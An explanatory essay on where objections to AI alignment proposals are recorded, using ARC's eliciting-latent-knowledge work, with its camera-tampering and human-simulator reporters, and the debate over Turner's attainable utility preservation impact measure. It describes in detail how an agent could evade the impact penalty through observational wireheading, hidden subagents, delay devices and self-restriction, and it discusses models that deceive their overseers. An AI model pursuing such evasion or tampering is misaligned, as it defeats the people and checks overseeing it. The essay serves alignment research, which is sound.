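# Forum comments, private documents and talks as the record of objections to AI alignment proposals

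## What is a counterexample to an alignment proposal, and where are they written down?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of its theoretical work consists of proposals, which are methods, usually for training a system, offered with some reason to expect the system to behave as intended. A counterexample is a described case in which all of a proposal's assumptions hold and the system still behaves badly. Producing one doesn't require building anything, and a paragraph is often enough, which helps explain why so many counterexamples are found in forum comments, shared documents and emails.

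Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), opens his essay *My research methodology* (2021) with a simple proposal and a case in which it fails. The proposal is to train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show after any sequence of actions, ask people to rate the predicted videos, and have the system carry out the plan that leads to the best-rated video. Suppose the model predicts the world better than the raters understand it. Some of the plans it can find will secretly take control of the cameras and make them show false footage. That footage can look better than any real future, so the system would choose such a plan. Christiano did not know whether or when this would happen. He thought it fairly likely eventually and could find nothing in the story that contradicted known facts, which was enough for him to reject the proposal.

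### Why one case can be enough

Whether a single counterexample should defeat a proposal depends on what the proposal promises. A method that only has to work on today's systems can survive a strange counterexample about future ones. But a method meant to hold in the worst case has to work for every way the trained system might plausibly turn out, so one exception refutes it. Computer scientists treat algorithms the same way. If an algorithm is supposed to always run fast, a single graph on which it runs slowly refutes that claim, however rarely the graph comes up in practice. Christiano draws the same comparison, but concedes that a story about the world, unlike a graph, can't be written down completely, so people end up arguing about which stories are plausible.

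The main reason for holding proposals to this standard is the fear, expressed by Christiano, Cotra and Xu in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), that a method which works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also expected the worst case to be easier to study in some ways, since researchers can work through simple invented examples without waiting for experiments. Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), compares this approach to that of cryptographers, who design for an eavesdropper who reads every message. Most messages have no such eavesdropper, but a scheme that is secure against one is also secure under milder conditions.

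Shlegeris also points out a limit to this reasoning. If a capable AI is searching for harmful actions that its overseers will miss, it will find them even if they are rare. But gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, doesn't search for models that deceive people. If training could produce a dangerous model but almost never would, that rarity does make the danger less likely. Many of ARC's counterexamples have the form "training might produce a model that does this." Such a counterexample refutes a worst-case claim, but by itself it doesn't establish how likely that outcome is.

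A commenter under Christiano's essay tried to clarify how strict the standard was by listing five versions, from weakest to strictest. In the first, developers only need a story about how their scheme works. In the next three, they must search hard for failures and conclude, respectively, that failure is not the most likely outcome, that no failure is plausible, or that no failure is physically possible. The fifth also requires a written argument, from concrete and very probable premises, that the scheme will not fail. Christiano replied that he saw no firm line between ruling out plausible failures and ruling out possible ones, and that the written argument was a further stage, which people could attempt after a long search had turned up no failure stories.

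### How strong an objection can be

The camera story refutes the video-rating proposal, at least if the proposal is supposed to cover systems more capable than their raters. Other objections show only that a proposal relies on an unstated assumption. When every method Christiano can think of looks doomed, he reviews the failure stories and may rule some out by adding an explicit assumption about the world. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence. Stories that violate the assumption no longer count against the proposal, which becomes conditional on it.

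Other objections only lower confidence in a proposal. One well-known argument is that training has more routes to a deceptive system than to a robustly aligned one. Shlegeris reads this as a claim about proportions, so if half of the models that training might find were aligned, the chance of survival would be a half. Such an argument can be very worrying without settling whether the proposal works. From here on, "decisive" describes an objection that either refutes a proposal or exposes an assumption the proposal needs.

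An objection's strength can change as people examine it, so someone who reads only the first version, or only the rebuttal, can reach the wrong verdict. Christiano's essay gives an example, an objection to imitative generalization. This proposal searches only among models of the world that people can understand, so that people can use the winning model to check whether the cameras show what is really happening. In his first failure story, the best model describes the world atom by atom, and the camera data can be read straight off the atoms. Facts about larger things, such as people or computers, then make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search drops them. This story fails because no computer can run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that contains that same computer. But the objection survives in a repaired version, where the model uses concepts that are lower-level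 than human ones, or simply alien to them. Christiano judged that this could really happen and went back to improving or replacing the method.

### ARC's propose-and-break method

Christiano alternates between proposing and breaking on his own. The ARC report splits the work into two roles, a builder and a breaker, and plays the game on a single problem. An AI runs a high-security vault that holds a diamond. Its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video that a predictor expects the camera to show. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must in some way have represented the swap, and the task is to train a second component, the reporter, that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions honestly. The first round goes like this:

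1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train the reporter on situations so simple that people are sure of the answers, and hope that its honesty carries over to hard ones.
2. The breaker proposes a test case. Here the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, and the two networks differ.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce. This is the "direct translator", which converts the predictor's variables into the human's variables and reads off the answer.
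4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. This is the "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible or inconsistent, and may ask the breaker for more detail.

If the builder wins the argument in the last step, the breaker has to find a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder has to find a new strategy.

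The breaker wins this round. T(x) is the translator's answer on a training example x, and S(x) is the simulator's. The training set contains only situations that people judge correctly, so T(x) = S(x) for every x in it. Training scores a reporter by its errors on those examples, so both reporters get the same score and training does not favor the honest one. If people mislabel even a few examples, the simulator copies their mistakes and scores better. The two reporters give different answers only when a plan fools people, and the reporter was meant for exactly that situation.

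Christiano and colleagues do not count borderline cases as counterexamples. The breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong about something concrete, and that the model "knows" the answer is wrong. The clearest sign that it knows is that it correctly predicts an event's visible consequences while denying that the event took place.

In a later round, the builder suggests that the person who planned the tampering should label the data. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, and the planner exploits one that an observer misses. A reporter that simulates the observer would then get the label wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that makes the best inferences it can using human concepts, in effect checking all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well as the honest one in training but still misses an attack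 that relies on physics no human understands.

So the builder adds AI assistants who extend human understanding. The breaker replies that gradient descent may reach some knowledge with far less computation than any process of assisted science. This matters because ARC wants a solution that needs few more resources than training the unaligned system would. The builder turns to imitative generalization, and the breaker points out that the network that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. When ARC opened a prize contest for new ideas, its *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine such difficult properties that an entry had to handle or show to be impossible.

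The report defends this informal approach on the condition that either side can be more precise when pressed, and it treats a vague counterexample that nobody can sharpen as a warning that intuition has gone too far. One obvious objection is that real neural networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets. The report accepts this, but argues that it would be odd for a method to succeed on messy systems and fail on a tidy one. Christiano adds that he has not seen a proposal that depends on messiness to work. This is a good answer to someone who claims that a method works in general, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know how likely the failure is.

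### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

In the comments under Christiano's essay, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, recalled an early objection to one of Christiano's proposals, about translating between languages with helpers who each know only one of them. Shah thought it was in a comment from around 2016 but could not find it. Christiano remembered discussing it at a workshop. Another commenter linked a 2016 thread that may contain the comment Shah had in mind.

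Much of the public part of this record is on two linked websites. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community site about human reasoning, and AI has always been one of its main subjects. The team that now runs it launched the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018, after a two-month open beta. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) wrote that a core goal was to make it easier for newcomers to start technical alignment research. In *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the team hoped the forum would become "the archive and library of the field" and argued that immediate publication, open rating and shareable links now suited the field better than journals or conferences. Their rule of thumb is that anything a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab or at a workshop belongs there, which includes a one-paragraph counterexample.

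Posting on the Alignment Forum is harder. In August 2021 only about 50 to 100 members could post and comment there without review, and working on alignment professionally did not guarantee membership. Everyone else could post on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator would promote the piece, or submit it to the forum directly. A direct submission appeared on LessWrong at once, and the forum's reviewers decided within three days whether to accept it. The two sites share a database, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but an objection on LessWrong may be missing from the Alignment Forum only because nobody promoted it.

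Comments under each post are threaded, and each has its own web address. Readers vote comments up or down, and according to the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019, with later updates), votes from users with higher standing, or karma, count for more. Comments that also appear on the Alignment Forum have a second score there, marked with an Omega. The ordinary vote means "I want to see more of this", so in 2022 the team added a separate vote for agreement, though neither vote is a test of whether a counterexample works.

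LessWrong also has shortform pages, where users post brief notes that the site stores as comments. *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, an essay on the software behind the site, describes shortform as a place for draft-stage thinking, which signals that ordinary posts should be longer and more careful. This makes shortform an obvious place for a researcher to post an unfinished objection.

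A user with enough karma can delete objections to a proposal they have posted. Users with more than 50 karma can delete comments on their own personal posts, and those with more than 2,000 can also do so on their posts that moderators have promoted to the front page. They can remove a whole thread without leaving a visible trace, though the site sends the commenter a private copy of the deleted text.

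The most recent count of LessWrong is *lesswrong 260509*, a dataset that an outsider compiled from the site's public interface in May 2026. It contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments on all subjects, excluding shortform. Half of the comments are 60 words or shorter. About a quarter of the posts have no comments, and the longest thread has 2,001. The dataset marks only 0.2% of comments as deleted, though that figure presumably excludes threads that left no record. In August 2021, the Alignment Forum team counted about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments on that forum alone.

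Many objections never reach either site. ARC released its report as a Google document and announced it in a forum post, *ARC's first technical report* (2021). The places where objections appear differ a good deal in who can read them and whether a reader can find the same text there later.

| Type of record | Who can read it | Does it have a stable address? |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Anyone, unless a moderator or the post's author deletes it | Yes, one for each comment |
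| Forum post | Anyone, once the author publishes it | Yes |
| Shared document | Whoever the owner allows, which may be everyone | Partly: the owner can change the text or close access |
| Email or chat | The people in the conversation | Usually none that outsiders can use |
| Talk | The audience, and others if someone publishes a recording | Only if a recording or transcript goes online |
| Paper | Anyone, or subscribers if the publisher charges | Yes, usually with a permanent identifier |

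## What does an objection that lives in a comment thread look like?

A robot ordered to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because its orders assign no value to the vase. Researchers call this kind of damage a side effect. An impact measure is a formula that penalizes the system for side effects, ideally without anyone having to list everything it should leave undamaged. In September 2018 Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, proposed an impact measure called attainable utility preservation in a long LessWrong post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Commenters soon raised objections, which ranged from pointing out a misplaced symbol to describing a scheme for taking over the universe unnoticed.

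### The proposal

Turner had just rejected the obvious approach of counting an agent's effects on the world. An agent penalized for every change, including changes other people make, has a reason to stop them from changing anything. If it is penalized only for its own changes, it has a reason to get others to make them. So he instead measured the agent's ability to pursue goals other than the one it has. Painting one car pink leaves that ability about the same, but covering the universe in pink cars does not.

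In the simplified form that Turner used in a later paper, the agent maximizes

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where:

- s is the current situation, a is the action the agent is considering, and ∅ is doing nothing.
- R is the reward the designers wrote, and R′ is what remains after the penalty.
- i runs over a set of auxiliary goals, which need not be things anyone wants.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable value of goal i, meaning how well the agent could do at i if it took action a and then pursued i as well as it could.
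- λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The vertical bars give the size of each difference and ignore its direction. An agent becomes less able to do other things when it uses up resources, and more able when it seizes them. Turner wanted to penalize both changes, since power helps with almost any goal.

The version in the 2018 post is more complex. Its auxiliary goals are all the computable functions that score a history of the agent's actions and observations from 0 to 1. A goal whose shortest program is ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so goals with longer programs count for less. The agent also divides each penalty by N times the impact of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip. N is a budget, and Turner suggested starting it very low and raising it until the agent becomes useful. The main goal is worth at most 1, so the agent never chooses an action whose scaled penalty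 is above 1.

In one of the post's examples, the agent's goal is to spill some paint. It has four equally weighted auxiliary goals: paint on the floor, no paint on the floor, being in a closet and being outside it. Spilling the paint makes one of the four unattainable, so the penalty is 1/4. With N = 1 and a reference impact of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 0.5, and the agent's total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Entering the closet, which has a one-way door, rules out two of the four goals and earns nothing, for a total of −1. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent spills the paint and stays out of the closet. In another example, the agent expects a person to shut it down. Disabling the off-switch would carry a scaled penalty of 1.9 because it would make goals attainable that the agent would otherwise lose, so the agent lets the person switch it off.

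Turner knew of several ways to cheat the penalty before he published. In one, "observational wireheading", the agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and shows it observations that keep every auxiliary goal exactly as attainable as before, leaving it free to pursue the main goal. Another was to delay the impact until after the period that the penalty covers. He responded with an extra rule, intent verification, which adds a prohibitive penalty of 1.01 to any action that fails to make the main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. He reasoned that building a device to fool the penalty does not advance the main goal, so the rule should penalize it.

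### Corrections and concessions

Some comments under Turner's post (his username is TurnTrout) only repaired the text. According to his first theorem, an agent can't change its ability to pursue its own goal without changing its ability to pursue some other goal. One commenter found the proof unclear, because an action can make both a good outcome and a bad one more likely. The commenter showed how to construct the second goal directly. Rohin Shah added that the theorem depends on including every computable goal. Suppose every auxiliary goal rewards only intact vases and flowerpots, and the agent starts in a room where everything is already broken beyond repair. Then no action can change any attainable value, and the penalty is always zero. Turner agreed, though he expected the result to hold informally for many smaller sets of goals.

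Another commenter objected to a sentence implying that an agent with perfectly human values would have no large impacts, because such an agent might well have large impacts that people want. Turner conceded the point and promised to fix the sentence. The post now has different wording, but the comment still quotes the original.

Victoria Krakovna's own measure, relative reachability, penalizes an agent for making situations unreachable. She doubted that an agent should be penalized for gaining ability, and thought such a penalty might push it toward worse solutions than safety requires. Her example was an off-switch that the agent can disable. If the switch is a signal from a supervisor, the agent should leave it alone, but if it is just an obstacle, the agent should remove it. The penalty treats both cases the same way, and the agent needs outside information to distinguish them.

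Daniel Filan worried about how the 2018 version scores fragments of history. One example is the goal of dancing on the first step of one's life and then doing nothing. When the agent later works out how attainable this goal is, it treats the next step as the first and concludes that it can still succeed. Turner replied that he intended this, since the measure should capture what the agent could do starting now.

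The cleverest short case in the thread uses only a device, with no second agent. Suppose the agent could seize control of the world in 100 steps. Normally each step would bring control closer than idling would, and the agent would be penalized for the difference. So it first builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it idles at least once along the way. It then gains control at step 101, whether it loses the step by idling or through the device. At every point on the route, acting and idling leave it equally able to pursue any goal that starts with seizing control, so the penalty is zero. Intent verification would seem to block the plan, because none of the steps makes the main goal more attainable than idling does, but the formula without that rule does not block it.

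The extra rule had its own problems. A commenter asked whether it would make an agent in a fully predictable world wait until the last possible moment, since acting sooner would gain it nothing. Turner agreed that it would in such worlds, but thought they would be uncommon. Shah observed that a related rule, against actions that inflate the reference impact, might forbid about half of the agent's possible actions, and Turner called this "a great point". He later posted an update saying he believed he had found a way to calculate long-term penalties that did not depend on how finely one divides the agent's actions.

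### The subagent objection

The post already required an impact measure to penalize creating powerful successors as much as becoming powerful, and Turner marked this requirement as met. His formula doesn't depend on who is to blame for an effect, so he thought that building a high-impact agent would be penalized about as much as being one. Commenters soon asked about copies without an off-switch and about helpers built so that the penalty would not detect them.

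The trick behind the objection, observational wireheading, is at least a few months older than the thread. Turner wrote in a reply to Stuart Armstrong that Daniel Demski had suggested it to him that summer, during a visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, so the earliest version the thread points to was a conversation. Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who had designed impact measures himself, compared two actions in a comment. One turns off the agent's observations for an hour. The other releases a subagent that kills everyone and replaces them with robots that behave as the people would have. Goals defined over what the agent sees don't distinguish between the two.

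The penalty fails because it measures what the *first* agent could attain, and a second agent can keep that quantity constant. Suppose λ = 1 and there are two auxiliary goals. The agent builds a helper to pursue the main goal without any penalty. The helper also watches the agent, and if the agent ever turned to an auxiliary goal, the helper would help or hinder it just enough to produce the score the agent would have reached alone. The figures below are invented, and each row treats a whole plan as one action.

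| Plan | Main reward | Attainable value, goal 1 | Attainable value, goal 2 | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Do a modest job | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Seize every resource | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Build a helper that seizes every resource | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Without the last row, the measure works as Turner hoped, and the modest job scores higher than the takeover. With it, the helper scores highest by a wide margin. Raising λ makes the problem worse over a wide range. At λ = 10, the modest job scores 0 and the helper still scores 0.90. Once the helper exists, its maker can do nothing and incur no penalty, whatever the helper is doing, because the formula compares each action with doing nothing at that same moment.

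On 25 September 2018, Armstrong published a more mathematical version as a separate post. He imagined two opening moves, one that does nothing and one that creates a hidden subagent, which then keeps everything the agent observes exactly as likely as before. Every auxiliary goal has a mirror-image goal that swaps the two moves and treats everything else alike. The mirror image has a program of about the same length, so it has about the same weight. Doing nothing changes the mirror image's attainable value by the same amount as creating the subagent changes the original goal's. The two moves' penalties, summed over all goals, are therefore nearly equal.

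Armstrong admitted to "a slight cheat". The goals in the post are about actions and observations, while his subagent was changing the world behind them. If the auxiliary goals tracked the world itself, Turner's measure would register the takeover. But someone would have to choose the right things to track, as in Armstrong's earlier proposal to penalize changes in an enormous list of variables, and Turner's measure was supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

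Turner answered that intent verification already ruled the plan out. Armstrong did not think the rule could separate cheating from restraint. He argued that an agent that makes one paperclip and tells the machine it wants no more has also taken a step that doesn't maximize paperclips. Any restrained plan contains such steps when examined closely enough, so a rule strict enough to stop the subagent would also stop restraint. Turner disagreed, saying that making one paperclip still beats doing nothing, which is what the rule compares each step with. He called it an open question how far this defense would hold. Armstrong then suggested a call or private messages, Turner accepted, and the public exchange on that point ended.

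The same post contained a weaker objection, which Turner and Armstrong did settle in the thread. Armstrong described a switch that scrambles the agent's actions in a predictable way. Turning it on changes little, since the agent can work around it, yet its measured impact would be huge. Turner replied that the switch does interfere with the agent's programmed ability to do nothing. Armstrong agreed, and added that mistaking a small impact for a large one wouldn't cause bad behavior, except perhaps under blackmail.

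Meanwhile, another version developed in the comments on a companion post, in which Turner had listed his requirements for impact measures. A commenter proposed a subagent whose only job is to keep the penalty from registering. The subagent spreads through the universe, replaces whatever it takes and lives on resources that would otherwise go to waste, such as the light of distant stars. Turner objected that the subagent would have to increase or decrease what other agents could achieve. The commenter answered that it would cancel each change exactly, giving up resources or destroying a surplus where necessary. When Turner relied on intent verification instead, the commenter changed the proposal to make the subagent slightly useful.

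In the commenter's last variant, the subagent is an ordinary maximizer with no explicit instruction to hide. It limits its own impact because it works out that its maker may build it only if it does. Turner called this "a really interesting point". His tentative answer was that building an agent that shares one's goals is useful for nearly any goal, so building one should itself carry some penalty, perhaps enough to make the original agent do the job alone. This is a reason to expect some penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty is large enough.

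One comment under the main post shows how small the penalty could be. An agent has free control over goal A and none over goal B, and its real goal, R, is very complicated. It builds a powerful helper that maximizes R but will switch to A on request. The helper greatly increases the agent's ability to achieve R without changing its ability to achieve A or B. But if R's program is 20 bits longer than the others, R counts about a million times less in the sum.

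Armstrong returned to the problem in 2020 with a sequence of five posts. In *Subagents and impact measures*, he looked at several kinds of impact penalty. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, he claimed that in many circumstances an agent can build a subagent, and the subagent can then become very powerful, without either step triggering the attainable utility penalty. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows the problem with a robot on a grid. The robot earns its reward by reaching a blue button in the east, behind a one-way door. A red button defines the penalty and gives a reward only the first time any robot steps on it.

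Suppose the red button is four moves away, each move of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, λ is 2, and the blue button is worth 1. While the robot waits, the attainable value of the red button is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the robot goes through the door alone, that value falls to 0 and the penalty is about 1.31, which is more than the blue button is worth, so it stays put. But if it first builds a second robot that will press the red button on request in exactly four moves, the attainable value is 0.66 on either side of the door, and crossing incurs no penalty. Building a faster helper that needs only two moves would raise the value to 0.81 and incur a penalty of 0.31, so the robot does better to build a helper no faster than itself.

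The replies to these posts narrowed the objection but didn't remove it. In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a reviewer wondered how much the promise to balance out every change would constrain a powerful subagent. A commenter thought the method was meant only to stop an agent from gaining power, not from abusing power it already had, and Armstrong's agent can build a subagent from the start. Someone else asked what would happen if the formula dropped the comparison with doing nothing. The agent would then have a reason to stop any human from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal, because the formula doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents.

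The most damaging reply is that an agent can evade the penalty without building a subagent. The penalty gives the agent a reason to restrict its own future options, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. Once restricted, the agent can attain equally little after any action, so there is no difference for the penalty to measure. A ban on building other agents would prevent only one way of evading the penalty.

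This objection is decisive, in the sense set out earlier, against the 2018 claim that the measure could restrain a very capable agent without any information about human values. It shows that the claim assumes the agent has no easy way to fix its own attainable values in advance. The objection applies much less to a system that can't build helpers or restrict its own future actions.

### The objection that traveled further

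A different comment mattered more, judging by later agreement. Shah mainly objected that Turner's agent might never do anything useful. He pointed out that a penalty of 1.01 on every action would forbid everything, yet satisfy nearly all of Turner's requirements. It arguably failed only the requirement that the concept feel natural, which Shah thought was a matter of taste. The example shows that the list of requirements was incomplete.

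From there he made a broader claim, that no impact measure can have all three of these properties:

- objectivity, meaning that it does not depend on human values
- safety, meaning that it prevents every catastrophic plan
- non-triviality, meaning that the AI can still do useful things

Shah did not claim to have proved this, and said he probably couldn't produce a concrete case in which Turner's method clearly failed. He weakly predicted that either the agent could not design a robot to care for the elderly within its impact limit, or some other goal and plan would pass the same limit and end in catastrophe. He also thought their argument kept following the same pattern, in which he would raise an odd case, Turner would say that another part of the method handled it, and Shah would still see no reason to think the method had captured the underlying idea.

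Turner mostly questioned how confident anyone could be in the impossibility claim. He had worked on the method for two months and doubted he had spent five minutes on how to relax it. He added that people had been wrong before about what impact measures could never do. This is a fair answer to an impossibility claim made without a proof, but it doesn't refute the claim, which any new measure still has to address.

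Within a year Turner had moved toward Shah's view. In a comment under Matthew Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), he wrote that his own list should no longer be the main guide and that Shah's three requirements were about right. Krakovna went further in 2021 on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI safety research, saying that an impact measure probably couldn't be both useful and independent of human values. She credited the point to Shah, as something he "was pointing out at some point". She illustrated it with Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, where judging what happens to the bucket requires knowing something about what people want from it.

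During LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2018, Turner wrote that he had spent much of the past year thinking about the teaching mistakes in this post, and was writing a new sequence to fix them. He now focused on power, arguing that an agent should be penalized for becoming more able to achieve its *own* goal. A critic replied that this version sets the reward and the penalty directly against each other, so the agent either does nothing or ignores the penalty, depending on λ. The critic thought Shah had made this point "somewhere".

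### What reached the papers

In December 2018 Turner announced a paper on the method in *Penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, promising a simpler formalization, new results and little notation. The paper became *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, which he presented at a conference on AI and ethics in 2020. A second paper that year, written with Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli, applied the method to larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules.

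The simpler formula resolved some objections. It scores situations rather than fragments of history, so Filan's dancer is no longer a problem, and it uses a chosen list of auxiliary goals instead of every computable one. But it lacks intent verification, which was Turner's main defense against Armstrong. Someone who knows only the formula in the paper may not know that this protection ever existed.

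| Objection | Outcome of the discussion | *Conservative Agency* |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem needs every computable goal (Shah) | Turner accepted it | The formula uses a chosen list of goals |
| Fragments of history give odd scores (Filan) | Turner disputed it | The new formula avoids it |
| Gains in ability should not cost anything (Krakovna) | Unresolved | The formula still charges for gains |
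| A device can make a takeover free | Intent verification seems to block it | The formula has no intent verification |
| A subagent can hold attainable values still (Armstrong) | Unresolved | The abstract does not mention it |
| No measure is objective, safe and useful at once (Shah) | Turner later accepted the three requirements | The abstract does not mention it |

The abstract focuses on tests in which the method matched or outperformed relative reachability. In small gridworlds like those in the 2018 post, an agent can move, push things and wait, but it cannot build another agent, so good results there don't show how the method handles subagents. The paper's aim was also narrower than the post's. On AXRP in September 2021, Turner described the paper as a way to demonstrate the approach, in which an agent keeps its ability to do many things so that it can still serve a human goal it doesn't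 yet know. Readers noticed the difference between the two texts. One asked under the post what they would miss by reading only the paper, and another posted objections to the paper in the same thread, unsure whether that was the right place.

Interest in the method faded after 2020. LessWrong lists 33 posts and comments that link to *Towards a New Impact Measure*, of which 31 date from 2018 to 2020, one from 2022 and one from 2024. The list includes Armstrong's 2018 post but none of the five posts in his 2020 sequence, so a reader who follows the links from the proposal will not reach the fullest statement of the subagent objection. By about 2025, those five posts had 16 comments in total on the Alignment Forum. The discussion produced no agreed fix, and in 2026 both the subagent objection and Shah's challenge still count against any claim that the method would restrain a highly capable agent.

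## Why do researchers put objections in private documents, emails and talks?

Armstrong and Turner argued about subagents in public until Armstrong suggested a call. Many other arguments about alignment start in private and stay there. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, noticed this when researchers invited him to comment on drafts in Google Docs. The drafts quickly filled with discussion, some of it from people who almost never wrote on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. He estimated that a draft often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some comments only corrected typos, but many were substantial, and authors left a lot of those out of the finished piece because they disagreed or had no room. He asked on LessWrong why people preferred to discuss drafts in private, and how to keep the ideas from going to waste.

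The factor of ten is one reader's impression. According to the Alignment Forum team's figures for August 2021, the average post had four or five comments, so a busy draft with ten times as many would have around 45.

### What a private draft offers

A member of the LessWrong team answered that Google Docs was better software for criticism. A comment appears beside the sentence it is about, a critic can suggest new wording, and the author revises the draft while dealing with each point. With a blog post, the author has to collect the comments, find the energy to rewrite the piece and then check whether the new version answers them. Posting something publicly also feels final, which makes a second draft seem odd.

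The other main reason was privacy. People who represent an organization have to consider how outsiders will read a casual remark, and some of them know things they can't share. But the team member thought a more common worry was being wrong in front of strangers. Someone who makes a rough but useful point in public may get replies that attack the wording, and then has to either defend the wording or appear to ignore a critic.

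Another contributor said that polishing a comment took three to five times as long as writing a rough one, and that this was often enough to remove the motivation to comment at all. One example was a remark that AIs might carry out a complicated sequence of actions. Colleagues take this as an illustration, but strangers may take it as a confident forecast, so the public version needs tedious qualifications. Most counterexamples to alignment proposals are remarks of this kind.

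An author who regularly circulated drafts defended the practice. He could pick the critics most likely to improve the work, and they had reason to make an effort because sending someone a draft implies a promise to take their criticism seriously, which nobody owes to every commenter on a public post. He could also make an embarrassing mistake without leaving it on the internet forever. He thought the whole field benefited when small groups refined early work and the public saw pieces whose authors were ready to stand behind them. Private comments need not be wasted, he argued, because critics could always rewrite them and post them publicly.

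The reply was "Empirically, people don't crosspost those comments." A critic who has already told the author about a problem gains little by writing it up again for strangers, and reminders don't change that. The defense is a good argument for keeping the first round of criticism private, but a much weaker one for keeping the comments private after publication. The LessWrong team member agreed that the comments were being wasted, and said Google Docs lacked a button for publishing them along with the text. The team was looking into something similar but couldn't promise it.

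Private review also leaves people out. One participant got access to "a couple of important and still unpublished drafts" only because they heard about them by accident and asked for an invitation. They also found commenting on drafts more stressful than commenting in public, since one foolish remark might mean no more invitations. The author who defended private drafts considered this exclusion a bigger problem than the wasted comments. As a partial remedy, he proposed that insiders watch the forums for good comments by outsiders and invite those people next time.

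### Conversation is faster, and leaves less behind

In a separate discussion of why some researchers avoided the forums, Rohin Shah described a later argument with Turner about impact measures. They switched from comments to private messages, and Shah estimated they reached a shared understanding about five times faster. He attributed this mostly to instant replies and somewhat to privacy, which let him state a view without justifying it and then explain only the parts Turner disputed.

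That speed made the messages harder for later readers to follow. Shah doubted that he would understand them if he reread them two months later, and he thought the exchange was unusually bad for bringing new people into the field. He posted a summary afterwards, but a summary depends on a participant finding the time to write it.

Shah also stayed away because he felt that most people on the two sites approached AI safety with assumptions he didn't share, such as a focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on precision over robustness to errors. He expected to find many critical comments from that perspective unhelpful, but felt obliged to answer them. He talked to people who understood his own view, but mostly elsewhere. If other researchers do the same, the objections missing from the forums come disproportionately from people who disagree with the forums' regular users, and someone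 who reads only the public threads will overestimate how much the field agrees.

Spoken objections are even harder to trace, and it is difficult to find a documented case of one first made in a talk. The closest examples are Demski's conversation with Turner about observational wireheading and the workshop discussion that Christiano recalled. Readers know about them only because Turner and Christiano happened to mention them in comments.

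### A counterexample sent privately to ARC

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem ARC illustrates with the diamond in a vault, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Training may instead produce a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Christiano and colleagues thought an honest reporter would be enough to keep people from choosing a plan that tampers with the camera. People wouldn't need to understand the tampering, as long as the reporter answered "no" when they asked whether the video showed what was really happening.

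One proposal is to install extra sensors that the predictor is never asked about, and show their readings to the people who label the training data. But the AI may detect these sensors, or infer where people would have put them. The human simulator can then predict those readings too, and answer as a person who had seen everything would.

A more ambitious version uses sensors that don't exist. Developers install a few at random and train a model to predict a sensor's readings from its description. They then ask it what hundreds of other sensors would have shown, and give people all the answers. Christiano published two counterexamples to this on 31 December 2021, in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*:

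- Every description in the training data refers to a real sensor. When the model gets a description of one that it knows doesn't exist, it may infer only that somebody typed a strange entry into the dataset, and predict whatever would follow from that.
- An AI that hunts for sensors and tampers with them would have tampered with the imaginary one as well. The correct prediction is then the false reading.

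Shah had sent ARC the same proposal privately, along with a counterexample. He later wrote that he had needed about five hours to learn the report well and one more hour to come up with both, though Christiano then clarified the idea considerably. The only public record of what he sent is a parenthesis crediting "Rohin in private communication", which doesn't specify which counterexample was his.

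Publishing objections let other people work on them. A prizewinner who had been on LessWrong for about a month posted a rebuttal of the arguments against imaginary sensors. Another of Christiano's counterexamples contains a mistake that any reader can find and fix. The counterexample concerns a plan to detect tampering after the fact by asking an AI for an experiment that would reveal something wrong with the room. The experiment could itself tamper with the room, making it look suspicious even if nobody had tampered with it before. Developers might therefore count the steps each experiment needs, on the theory that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch.

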